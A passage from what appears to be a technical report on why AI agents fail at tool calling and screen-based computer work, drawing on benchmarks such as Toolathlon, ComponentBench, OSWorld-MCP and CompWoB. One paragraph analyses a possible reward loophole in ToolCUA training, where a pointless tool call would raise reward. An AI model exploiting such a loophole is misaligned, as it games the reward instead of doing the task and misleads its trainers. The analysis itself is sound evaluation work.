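Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 scored 83.3% on MCP-Atlas and 61.7% on Toolathlon. The later card for Claude Opus 5 reports higher scores on both benchmarks, and the card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes another Toolathlon result.

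| Model | MCP-Atlas | Toolathlon, original tasks | Toolathlon-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 59.9% | 79.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 61.7% | 79.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.3% | 61.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | – | 80.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 77.8% |

*A dash means that these cards give no score.*

The large jump between the two Toolathlon columns comes from corrections to the test. Anthropic found that roughly a quarter of the original tasks were impossible to satisfy. The benchmark's creators then released Toolathlon-Verified in June 2026, after people had reviewed every instruction, answer and checking script. Opus 4.8 gained 20 points without any change to the model. That gain is consistent with the share of impossible tasks, since an agent that solves 80% of the possible tasks scores 60% overall when only 75% are possible. More than half of Opus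 4.8's failures on the original version were probably caused by faults in the benchmark.

The remaining differences between these models are small. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on Toolathlon-Verified is less than one task out of 108. Fable 5.1 lost up to 1.2 points because its safety filters ended four of its 324 runs. On MCP-Atlas, changing the judge moved a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points, so a one-point lead there is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

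Tool use is still not fully reliable. Opus 5 solved 87.0% of the Toolathlon-Verified tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 73.1% in all three.

### Which stages fail most often

Bandi and colleagues ran 20 models on MCP-Atlas and had a language model assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures. It attributed 36.7% to tool calls and 63.3% to what they call cognitive failures, such as stopping too early or combining the evidence wrongly. The cognitive failures include misreading a tool's response (7.6% of all failures). This report counts reading the result as part of tool use, which raises the share for tool use to about 44%.

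Shares of failures can be misleading when models fail at different rates. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote malformed arguments in 11.8% of its failures and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 5.7%, which makes the stronger model look worse. But Haiku failed almost three times as many tasks. Multiplying each share by the model's failure rate gives the number of failures per 100 tasks:

| Model | Malformed arguments | Wrong tool | No tool used | Failed recovery | All four |
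|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 15.4 | 3.4 | 27.9 |
| o3 Pro | 2.2 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

*Failures per 100 tasks, calculated from the results of Bandi and colleagues. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

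All five models write malformed arguments at fairly similar rates. They differ most in how often they fail without using a tool at all. Training a weak model to write better-formed calls would therefore fix only a small part of its tool-use failures on this benchmark.

The labels are less certain than the pass rates. The model that assigned the labels could see a reference solution, which may have influenced where it judged that a run went wrong. Dong and colleagues' AI judges also agreed less about why an agent had failed than about whether it had. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 0.3 and 22.3, but they might explain a gap of one point.

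### Which features of a task cause errors

The best evidence would come from matched pairs, such as the same task run with 10 tools and with 100. Most available results compare different tasks or different runs, so they more often suggest causes than establish them.

**Many tools, or tools that look alike.** Li, Zhao and colleagues expect extra tools to make a task harder, because the agent has to pick out the relevant ones. MCP-Atlas includes tools from similar categories for this reason, but Bandi and colleagues leave testing the same tasks without them to future work. The best models still seem to do well with many tools. Opus 4.8 scores about 80% on Toolathlon-Verified, with an average of 70 tools per task, and 82% on MCP-Atlas, with 15. This is only weak evidence that the number of tools has little effect, because the tasks and scoring also differ.

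Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, come closer to a controlled test. They compared runs that reached the same situation and then continued with different tools. In 49% of these situations, the tool that the model ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative. The runs shared the same context, so a harder task can't explain the difference. But the figure may overstate the problem. If two tools are equally good, chance will make one look better in a limited number of runs, and the model will seem to have chosen wrongly about half the time.

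**Nested arguments.** Some tools need arguments inside other arguments. To find invoices from March, for example, an agent might have to give a database tool a filter containing a date condition, which contains a start date and an end date. At each level, the agent has another chance to leave out a field or misplace a value. The MCP-Atlas results group nested and flat malformed arguments together, so they don't show how much nesting adds to the error rate.

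**Values that the agent has to infer.** Toolathlon's instructions are often vague on purpose. One task asks for safety results in the "Week3" sheet of a spreadsheet, and the agent has to work out the format from the sheets for the first two weeks. CAR-bench has similar "disambiguation" tasks, which test how an agent handles an unclear request. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46% of these on all three attempts, compared with 80% of the ordinary tasks, and GPT-5 solved 36% compared with 66%. Models from several developers show large drops, but the two groups contain different tasks, so some of the gap may have other causes.

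A tool may return too much text, such as the full code of a web page or every row of a database. This happened in roughly 15% to 35% of Toolathlon runs, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often when it did. Li, Zhao and colleagues note that these tasks are often logically simple, such as comparing prices, so task difficulty is less likely to explain the lower success rate. However, an agent can cause the problem itself by listing a whole database when it could have searched for one record. Long outputs may therefore be partly a sign of poor tool use as well as a cause of failure.

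**Tool errors.** Models that got more errors from tools did not do noticeably worse on Toolathlon overall. For most models, though, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the effect was strongest for GPT-5. The findings are compatible because a model that explores more will trigger more errors but can learn from the messages how the tool works, while any one model makes more errors on tasks it understands poorly. Calls to tools that don't exist are a clearer warning sign, and the leading models make few of them.

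An error message is useful only if it points to the real problem. If the currency tool returned "service unavailable" for an invalid code, a sensible agent would wait and repeat the same bad call. In one Toolathlon task, the tools for a website had no function for updating a page, but the instructions mentioned a file with an access token that would have let the agent update the page with a short script. DeepSeek-V3.1 tried several times to use the website's tools or search the web, then stopped after 28 turns without making the update.

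Going back a few steps often doesn't help either. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that 95% of failed runs still couldn't be recovered after the agent went back one step, and 76% after it went back four. The decisive mistake may have come much earlier, or the model may have been unable to do the task from any starting point. These figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

**Rules about when to use a tool.** AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, places agents in a simulated company with 47 applications. Agents have to search for the right functions, follow several layers of business rules, and avoid distractions planted in the data. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 31.4% of its tasks, compared with 77.8% on Toolathlon-Verified. The rules may account for some of this difference, but so may the search, the distractions and the larger number of calls. Running the same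 tasks without the rules would show how much they matter.

Li, Zhang and colleagues report that success falls sharply as a task requires more calls. The pattern is weaker in Toolathlon, where the third of tasks with the most turns was no harder than the middle third, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did slightly better on the longest third. Li, Zhang and colleagues count the calls that a task requires, whereas Toolathlon counts the turns that agents took. The number of required calls is the better measure of length here, because agents that give up early take few turns, which can make a task look short.

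*LiveMCPBench* (2025) shows that the number of calls and the number of tools can vary separately. It has 527 tools, nearly as many as Toolathlon, but Claude Sonnet 4 took only 5.6 turns per task. A test could measure which does more harm by giving agents short and long tasks with the same set of tools, then repeating both with a smaller set.

### Remedies

**Tool search** is meant for large collections of tools. The harness normally puts every tool description into the conversation, where hundreds of them take up space and distract the model. Tool search instead starts the model with one search function. The model describes the tool it needs and receives only the few descriptions that match.

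This replaces one risk with another, because the agent can't select a tool that the search fails to return. MCP-Atlas tasks need about four tools on average. If a search found each one 95% of the time, independently, it would find all four in only

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of tasks. The agent therefore needs to be able to search again in different words. *LiveMCPBench* criticises earlier search systems for following a fixed sequence that leaves little room to change course after a failed call.

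Scores on Toolathlon and MCP-Atlas don't measure how well tool search works, because both benchmarks give the agent a fixed set of tools. Toolathlon loads every tool from each server that a task uses. AutomationBench requires search, but its scores combine the effect of searching with that of everything else in the task. To measure the benefit of search, a tester would need to run the same tasks twice, once with all the tool descriptions loaded and once with search.

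**Clearer descriptions** affect the first stage and the arguments. A warning in the currency tool's description would help, but it is safer for the tool to reject "$" with a message that a three-letter code is required. The mistake is then visible instead of silent, even if the warning has no effect. The closest measured result is the large gain on one-step tasks in *DocOS*, but its documents explained how to do the whole task, so a better tool description would probably help less.

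The harness can help agents handle errors and long outputs better. In the software that Toolathlon builds on, a call to a nonexistent tool ends the run by default. Li, Zhao and colleagues changed this so that the agent sees the error and can continue. They also truncated any output longer than 100,000 characters and let the agent search the full text and read it in pages of 10,000 characters. Even with this access, most models did worse on runs with long outputs. Returning only the relevant rows might work better.

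More reasoning before each call did not help GPT-5 on Toolathlon. It solved 30.6% of tasks at its normal reasoning setting and 29.0% at its high setting, a difference within the variation between runs. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that looking for new information matters more than thinking longer about what the agent already has.

**Training the choice of tool** had better results. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to estimate, before each call, which of several candidates was most likely to lead to success, a form of lookahead. They used its estimates to train the agent and to guide it during tasks. Tool F1 and task success improved with several underlying models on three tool-use benchmarks, Toolathlon, TOUCAN and TRAJECT-Bench. The gains support the idea that models often choose tools badly when they rely on their first preference, but the results don't show how much of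 the improvement came from training and how much from guidance during tasks.

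## Working through the screen and choosing between screen and tool

An agent that works through the screen instead of calling a tool can understand the task and still fail. Many tasks can be done either way, so the agent has to choose, and a bad choice can spoil a run even if the agent is good at both clicking and calling tools.

### How a missed click can look like bad planning

To change the travel entry in the invoice spreadsheet, the agent first decides to click its cell. Grounding turns the decision into a position, such as 840 pixels from the left edge and 412 from the top. The harness clicks there, and the next screenshot shows the result. If the position is one row too low, the click selects the wrong cell, and no error message appears because selecting that cell is also a valid action.

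The agent might then type 200 into the wrong row, find that the travel row still shows 300, and repeat the same steps. Someone reading the transcript would see it redoing work it had already reported as finished, and could easily conclude that it had lost track of its progress.

Guan and colleagues describe two cases of this kind from ComponentBench, their test of web components. GPT-5 mini had to drag "Editor" from a list of available roles to a list of assigned roles. It started the drag one row too high and moved "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" too but never moved "Admin" back, so the final list looked as if the agent had misunderstood the request. In the other case, GPT-5.4 mini had to rearrange a column of cards to match a reference panel. It misread the panel, concluded that the cards already matched, and spent all 20 steps reporting that the task was complete.

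Repetition like this is weak evidence about the cause. Of the 8,864 failed runs that Guan and colleagues classified, 55.8% ended in a loop of repeated actions, and loops were common whatever the underlying fault. A more useful check is to record which element lay under each click and compare it with the target named in the agent's output. Rerunning the task with element identifiers in place of coordinates, as in Guan and colleagues' matched comparison, can also show whether grounding was at fault.

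### What a grounding score measures

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding by itself. Each of the benchmark's 1,581 items pairs an instruction with a single screenshot. The model returns a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the box an annotator drew around the target. The screenshots come from three operating systems and 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. The targets cover only 0.07% of the screen on average, which on a 1,920 by 1,080 display is a square about 38 pixels wide.

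The best model scored 18.9% when the benchmark came out. Li, Meng and colleagues raised that model's score to 48.1% without further training, by having a second model suggest where the target was likely to be and cropping the image to that area. Much of the difficulty was therefore in searching a large, crowded image.

Newer models do far better on the full image. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores without tools of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, misses fell by about two thirds. Performance on long tasks improved less. On the offline part of *OSWorld 2.0*, the partial score rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to 100%. The two models differ in much more than click accuracy, but this suggests that missed clicks did not cause most of the unfinished work.

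ScreenSpot-Pro leaves out much of screen work. The instruction already specifies the target, so the model doesn't have to work out what to click. Every item also asks for a single click, as *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) points out, so the benchmark doesn't test dragging a slider or selecting text. *PointerBench* (2026), another one-step test, warns that its scores don't cover planning, recovery from errors or screens that change. It adds that an agent that does well on interactive tasks may still miss very small targets.

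In real work, the target may not be on the screen. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives results for this case on OSWorld-G, a grounding test that includes some impossible requests. NorthCUA-Pro located 91.7% of visible targets but correctly declined only 75.9% of requests whose target was absent. The second figure is fairly imprecise because it comes from just 54 items. Still, an agent that returns a point when the target is absent will click on something, and the run continues from there. The same model answered correctly on all three attempts for only 87% of items, so it got some targets right on one attempt and wrong on another.

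A target's position can also matter. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) places controlled targets at different points on a screen and finds that accuracy can drop sharply in certain regions, even when the target is easy to see. A benchmark that shows each target in only one place can't reveal these drops.

Some clicks recorded as misses still have the intended effect. For example, clicking the label beside a checkbox often ticks the box, even though the click may land outside the annotated area. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) therefore proposes grading clicks by their effect. This matters more as scores approach 100%, because disputed clicks can then make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

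### Operating a control after finding it

ComponentBench tests the next stage, in which the agent has found a control and must operate it. The checker counts only what the agent has committed, so if a calendar has an "OK" button, choosing the right date doesn't count until the agent presses it. A person did every task twice, averaging 4.8 seconds in the recordings the benchmark kept. Agents get up to 20 steps.

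Gemini 3 Flash achieved the highest overall score, 95.2%, using Browser-Use, a harness that also gives the model information from the page's code and allows up to four actions per step. With screenshots and coordinates alone, the same model scored 85.4%. Success varied widely between components. Agents succeeded on 91.6% of tasks with buttons, links, tabs and similar controls, but failed most of the time with some other components.

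| Component | Agents' success rate | Steps a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resizable table columns | 24.4% | 1.7 |
| Divider between two panes | 38.3% | 1.3 |
| Slider with two handles | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| Rich text editor | 40.7% | 4.9 |
| Adjustable meter | 46.5% | 1.6 |
| Date-and-time range picker | 48.9% | 10.5 |
| Board of movable cards | 52.1% | 1.4 |

*Averages over six models and four ways of observing and acting, from Guan and colleagues.*

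The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty here. Agents did better on the date-and-time range picker, which takes a person more than ten steps, than on the divider, which takes one drag. Nine types of component that take a person at most two steps had success rates below 60%, and all nine involved spatial manipulation.

One likely reason is that a person watches the value change while dragging and stops at the right moment, whereas an agent usually picks an end point in advance and sees the result only in the next screenshot. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to set a server's load meter to 42%. The bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel was worth about one percentage point. The agent's grounding was correct, since it chose the right bar at once, but it couldn't translate a distance on the screen into a value. It dragged the bar from 15% to 28%, then made smaller and smaller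 adjustments until its steps ran out.

Guan and colleagues found this problem, which they call a calibration error, in 20.2% of the failed runs. In another 19.9%, the agent lost a temporary state, such as an open menu or a text selection, before it could use it. The agent left out a final "Apply" or "Save" in 11.6% and acted on the wrong target in 11.2%. The missing "Save" occurs here in tasks of two or three steps, though at the end of a long task it might be mistaken for poor planning or a failure to check the work.

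The exact shares depend on the method. Those figures came from a set of rules applied to the action logs of five models. When an AI model labelled 2,752 failures by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it attributed 31.6% to the wrong target, but that share may include some calibration errors, which had no separate category. Even by this higher figure, most failures had causes other than aim.

Crowded pages make aiming harder. Moderate clutter lowered success by 14.3 percentage points for agents that used screenshots and coordinates, but by only 0.2 points for agents that also had a text list of the page's elements. The cluttered pages contained different tasks from the clean ones, but both groups of agents faced the same tasks, so harder tasks can't explain the difference between the groups. GPT-5.4 did better with coordinates on clean pages (86.1% against 81.6%) but better with the text list on moderately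 cluttered ones (82.3% against 72.6%).

No single method of acting was best for every component either. In complex editors, agents averaged 83.6% with Browser-Use and 46.4% with coordinates. In drag-and-drop tasks, they averaged 57.4% with coordinates but 29.7% with Browser-Use, because commands that act on the page's code can't reproduce a real drag. Giving an agent only the method with the higher overall average would therefore make some tasks much harder.

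These numbers may be too low for current agents. The models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and Guan and colleagues note that their harness didn't show a cursor or use the developers' own computer-use software. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model they tried with coordinates on a harder set of 912 tasks, completing 65.4%.

### Adding tools to desktop tasks

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents choose between screen and tool by adding 158 tools to OSWorld's short desktop tasks. At every step, the agent can click and type or call a tool. Installing an extension in the code editor VS Code, for example, takes at least four screen actions or one tool call.

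To build the tools, Jia and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write code for every task and made tools from the 72 programs that worked. They added 192 tools from existing MCP servers, then removed duplicates and any tool that fitted only one task. The final set covers seven applications and includes 25 distractor tools.

Reviewers then divided the 361 tasks into 250 where at least one tool would make the work substantially more efficient and 111 where none would. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the 333 feasible tasks, of which 238 benefit from tools and 95 don't.

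The benchmark's measure of route choice is the tool invocation rate:

tool invocation rate = (*n*ₜ + *n*ₙ) / (*N*ₜ + *N*ₙ)

Here *N*ₜ is the number of tasks where tools help, and *n*ₜ is how many of them the agent completed using a tool. *N*ₙ is the number of tasks where tools don't help, and *n*ₙ is how many of those it completed without one.

A failed run adds nothing to this rate, even if the agent chose the right route, so the rate can never exceed the agent's accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate among the single models, 36.3%, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign that models use tools too little. But Claude completed only 43.3% of the tasks, so it took the expected route in about 84% of its successes. The formula also partly explains the link that Jia and colleagues report between higher invocation rates and higher accuracy.

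The rate is clearer when divided by accuracy, which gives the share of successes in which the agent used a tool. Hu and colleagues report almost the same overall accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.1%) and Qwen3.5-397B (40.8%). On tasks where tools help, Gemini used a tool in 84% of its successes and Qwen in only 2%. An agent can evidently ignore the tools and still complete about as many of these tasks.

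Whether tools raise accuracy depends on whose comparison one reads.

| Agent | Comparison | Screen only | Screen and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Jia and colleagues | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jia and colleagues | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Jia and colleagues | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Hu and colleagues | 47.7% | 43.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Hu and colleagues | 61.9% | 48.4% |
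| EvoCUA-32B | Hu and colleagues | 52.6% | 40.5% |

*Jia and colleagues' results are for a budget of 50 steps.*

The tools helped most where the agent was poor at working through the screen. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to copy a spreadsheet's "Revenue" column to a new sheet. Without tools it failed to select the column, but with them it created the sheet, copied the data, and switched to the new sheet to check the result.

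Adding tools helps Claude 4 Sonnet in one comparison and hurts it in the other. Its scores with tools are nearly the same in both, so almost all of the difference comes from its scores without them. Jia and colleagues ran every model in the same harness and warn that some results may therefore differ from those in the original OSWorld set-up. Hu and colleagues left out the infeasible tasks. Either difference could matter, so it is unclear whether tools help or hurt even this one model. If an agent's screen-only set-up is weak, adding tools will look more useful than it is.

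Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to confusion over when to click and when to call a tool. Claude 4.5 Sonnet took fewer steps on average with tools than without (19.1 versus 23.3), but it completed fewer tasks.

A long list of tools may add to the confusion. The harness in *OSWorld-MCP* normally offers only the tools for the application in use. Jia and colleagues also ran the same tasks with all 158 tools available. This is close to the matched comparison that the tool-calling benchmarks lack. With all the tools available, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Among its successes on tasks where tools help, the share that used a tool fell from 82% to 69%.

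However, small differences in this test may not be reliable. In another change, Jia and colleagues put the tool descriptions in random order instead of alphabetical order, and accuracy rose from 9.9% to 18.0% on the tasks where tools don't help. They suggest that the order gives hints about other ways to solve a task, but chance could also explain much of the increase.

### Training an agent to choose a route

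Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to choose between screen and tools. They first had to deal with a shortage of examples, because most recordings of computer use contain only clicks and keystrokes. Their solution was to invent the tools:

1. An AI model reads a successful recording and describes tools that could have replaced parts of it. Several clicks through a browser's menus might become `chrome_open_language_settings`. Nobody has to build the tool, because the recording already contains the screenshot that shows its result.
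2. The model rewrites the whole recording as tool calls. A program then swaps some of the calls back to the original clicks and removes those tools from the list, so the agent has to click where no tool exists.
3. The agent learns to imitate these mixed recordings. It then gets extra practice on the steps where the recording switches between screen and tool.
4. Finally, the agent attempts real tasks in groups of 32 runs, and training favours the runs that earn an above-average reward.

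The reward in the last stage is

*R* = *R*_format + *R*_accuracy + 0.4 *R*_tool + 0.2 *R*_length

The first two terms reward a valid output and a completed task. The other two apply only to successful runs. *R*_tool is 1 if the agent called at least one tool on a task labelled as suited to tools, or called none on a task labelled as unsuited, and 0 otherwise. *R*_length compares the run's number of steps *s* with the group's average *m*:

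*R*_length = 1 + (*m* − *s*) / *m*  if *s* < *m*

*R*_length = exp(−(*s* − *m*) / (30 − *m*))  if *s* ≥ *m*

where 30 is the maximum number of steps. If the average is 20, a successful run of 15 steps gets 1.25 and one of 25 steps gets about 0.61. After weighting, the shorter run earns 0.25 and the longer one about 0.12.

This reward has a possible loophole. On a task labelled as suited to tools, a single pointless tool call would add 0.4 to the reward. When the average length is 20 steps, the extra step would lower the reward for a shorter-than-average run by only 0.01. The trained agent doesn't seem to have exploited the loophole much, because it used a tool in only about a third of its successes on such tasks.

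Training raised accuracy with tools from 28.2% to 46.8%, but most of that gain seems to come from better use of the screen. When Hu and colleagues took the tools away, the trained agent still scored 42.9%, compared with 29.0% for the original model. Accuracy also rose slightly more on tasks where tools don't help (20.0 points) than on tasks where they do (18.1 points). The change in the effect of tools is a better estimate of how much the agent improved at choosing between screen and tool. Access to tools lowered the original model's accuracy by 0.8 points and raised the trained agent's by 3.9.

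Hu and colleagues also trained a version on screen actions alone, which reached 42.1%. They conclude that mixed training is more effective, but its advantage depends almost entirely on having tools to use. Without tools, the agent with mixed training scored less than one point higher than the screen-only one.

Hu and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time, and the results suggest that both the mixed recordings and the reward matter. Without the mixed recordings, the agent made almost no tool calls for most of its training. Without the tool and length terms in the reward, its accuracy was about 7 points lower after 20 rounds of training, and its tool use fluctuated without a clear trend.

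Some of the benefit carried over to Windows, although the last stage of training used only Linux tasks. On 107 Windows tasks, adding tools raised the trained agent's accuracy from 37.7% to 40.5% but lowered the original model's from 28.0% to 26.8%. The trained agent's gain is only about three tasks, so it is weak evidence by itself.

In one successful run, the trained agent chose well between tool and screen. Its task was to add two folders to a workspace in VS Code, and it called a tool twice to add them. A dialog then appeared, and the agent clicked the button to confirm that it trusted the folders' authors.

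### How working styles differ on long tasks

The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* last much longer and leave more room for different styles of work. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on those and the same share on the screen. The benchmark's appendix instead sorts each run by its dominant style, with somewhat different results.

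| Model | Mainly code or files | Mainly screen | Planned mixture | Churn | Zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 5% | 20% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 27% | 47% | 12% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 14% | 62% | 7% | 22% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13% | 11% | 33% | 43% | 45% |

*Share of runs. "Churn" means that searching, retries or changes of strategy dominated the run. The zero scores follow from the appendix's table of outcomes; the main text gives 31% for Opus 4.7.*

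GPT-5.5's style is efficient, but it can violate an application's requirements. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to add approved purchases to an order form in a spreadsheet. It edited the XML inside the workbook file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. In another, a tutorial explained how to animate slides with Morph, which moves editable objects from one slide to the next. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the technique but produced a series of rendered images, which left nothing for the user to edit.

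Direct editing can cause problems when an application does more than store the visible result. A spreadsheet has formulas and protected cells, and a presentation links objects to their animations. If a script in the invoice task replaced the formula for the total with the correct number, the total would be right only until somebody changed an entry. When the task depends only on data that the agent can read and write reliably, both the screen and direct editing can work, as they did in one *OSWorld 2.0* task. In other cases, the agent should at least reopen the file in its application and check that everything still works.

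Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the screen in those two tasks but still failed both. It kept the order form intact but missed a message approving a purchase, and its slides contained approximate pictures instead of the objects that Morph needed. Working through the screen can also be worse than using a tool, for instance when a button moves before the click arrives.

Switching back and forth between the screen and tools appears to be worse than favouring either one. MiniMax M3 had by far the most churn and the most runs with a score of zero. Each switch uses steps and can leave work half-finished, such as a file that a script has partly changed and the agent then edits by hand. *OSWorld 2.0* calls failing to settle on one style a separate failure mode.

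The evidence for that is weak. The pattern depends mainly on MiniMax M3, because among the other three models, Opus 4.7 had the most churn and the fewest zeros. The category also covers searching and retrying, so it isn't a clean measure of switching between screen and code. Churn may also be a result of failing rather than a cause, since an agent that is getting nowhere will try something else, just as the agents in ComponentBench repeated actions because they were already stuck.

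*OSWorld 2.0* calls these patterns descriptive rather than causal because it ran each model once per task and did not separate a model's style from its ability. A stronger test would run the same model on the same tasks with only the screen, with only code, and with a free choice between them. If free choice did worse than the better of the two fixed routes, switching would be a plausible cause of the failures.

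## Combining known skills in new tasks

An agent may click accurately, call tools correctly and choose well between the two, but fail when a task combines these skills in an unfamiliar way. Such failures are still hard to measure, mainly because tasks that combine skills are usually longer.

### The original test: "jump twice"

The best-known test of compositional generalisation used small language networks, not agents. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) generated 20,910 commands such as "walk left and run twice", each with one correct sequence of actions, and trained networks to translate commands into actions. When they held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of them correctly. They then held out every combination containing "jump". Training still included "jump" alone, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and similar commands,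 but the best network translated only 1.2% of the held-out commands correctly. When they held out combinations containing "turn left" instead, the best result was 90.3%, probably because the turning action also appears in other commands, such as "walk left".

In a separate test of length, Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands needing up to 22 actions and tested them on commands needing 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. Preventing it from stopping too early raised its score to 60.2%, so much of the failure came from answers that were too short. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) points out that long sequences are hard for such networks anyway. Length can't explain the failure on "jump twice", which needs only two actions. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that these commands don't necessarily test strong generalisation, so passing the test may be weaker evidence than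 failing it.

### Joining web tasks that agents can already do

*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear result for web agents. Its benchmark, CompWoB, has 50 tasks. Each joins two to eight tasks from MiniWoB, a set of small simulated web pages on which the best agents already succeeded more than 90% of the time. In one CompWoB task, the agent must select some checkboxes, enter a password and close a dialog. The instructions are linked by "and then", and a run succeeds only if the agent completes every part.

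The study compared two kinds of agent. Prompted agents used a general model, usually GPT-3.5, with a few worked examples. Fine-tuned agents used much smaller models trained on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations of the single tasks. Neither kind received examples of the composite tasks.

| Agent | Single tasks | Composites | Composites, order of instructions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agents, average | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
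| Fine-tuned agents, average | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| RCI, a prompted agent, with GPT-3.5 | 90.6% | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| RCI with GPT-4 | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |

The composites took an average of 7.2 steps, twice as many as the single tasks. If an agent makes errors at a constant rate per step, doubling the length squares its success rate. That would give about 88% for the prompted agents and 73% for the fine-tuned ones. Both did worse, the prompted agents far worse, so the extra steps alone don't explain the fall. The composites also had longer instructions and more deeply nested pages, both of which were associated with lower success.

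Some of the prompted agents' failures may also come from not knowing how to do a part, rather than from difficulty combining the parts. RCI received worked examples for at most two parts of each composite, even when there were more, and another agent, Synapse, received examples for only one. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the composites had only two parts, and RCI still averaged 28.7% with examples for both.

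The reversed instructions are a better test because length can't explain the result. Furuta and colleagues changed "do A, and then do B" into "do B, after doing A", and kept the parts, the page and the number of steps the same. The fine-tuned agents' success rate fell by 24 points and the prompted agents' by 7. In one failed run, the agent followed the order of the words and ticked a box before entering the password. The single-task examples always ran from left to right, which may have taught agents to carry out steps in the order they are mentioned. This failure is partly one of planning, since the agent has to work out which part comes first.

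These models are now several generations old, and just replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 nearly doubled RCI's success rate on the composites. In later benchmarks, one part of a task also often produces something that the next part needs. In CompWoB, by contrast, an agent could write an email even after failing to log in, and it failed the task only because the final score required both.

### Passing information from one subtask to the next

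*Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* sorts composite tasks into three types by what their parts share. Its benchmark, UI-NEXUS, has 100 phone tasks that take at least 14 steps on average. The invoice task could provide an example of each type.

| Type | What joins the subtasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple concatenation | Nothing but the instruction | Archive last year's invoices, then turn on notifications |
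| Context transition | One subtask needs another's result | Convert the travel total, then enter the result in the spreadsheet |
| Deep dive | The agent must reason about what it found | Read the spending rule, work out which invoices it covers, then change those entries |

Agents did better when a person divided the tasks into subtasks and supplied any information that had to pass between them. The study tested this on the first two types of task.

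| Agent | Concatenation, whole | Concatenation, divided | Context transition, whole | Context transition, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 55% | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 40% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 35% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 10% | 45% | 13% | 80% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Dividing the tasks helped every agent more when information had to pass between the parts (context transition) than when it didn't (simple concatenation). M3A gained 33 points on context transition and 15 on concatenation, and UI-TARS gained 67 and 35. On whole tasks, though, M3A and UI-TARS scored slightly higher on context transition than on concatenation. Both agents seem to have found the parts of the context-transition tasks easier, which offset the difficulty of joining them.

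The percentages come from only 20 concatenation tasks and 15 context-transition tasks, so a single task shifts them by 5 or 7 points respectively. Still, the extra gain appears for all five agents.

Length is a weaker objection here than in CompWoB, because both forms of a task require the same work. It still applies, because an agent that starts each subtask afresh has a shorter history to deal with. This matters for UI-TARS, which sees only its last five screenshots. UI-TARS often did a few actions on one subtask, switched to another and went back again without finishing either. This could be a failure to combine the subtasks or to remember which one it was doing.

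Other failures had little to do with combining skills. OS-Atlas sometimes turned Bluetooth on and then tapped the switch again, which turned it off. Because it couldn't detect when a single subtask was complete, splitting tasks into subtasks didn't help it much.

### A scheduler that hands over one subtask at a time

AGENT-NEXUS, a system from the same study, automates the help that a person gave in the divided tasks. It puts a scheduler, run by the general model GPT-4o, above an ordinary phone agent. On the invoice task, it might work like this:

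1. The scheduler reads the instruction and the current screen, and drafts a list of subtasks.
2. It gives the phone agent only the first one, "Open the shared folder and read the spending rule."
3. It stores the result, that the team can charge two thirds of a travel invoice, in a memory outside the phone agent.
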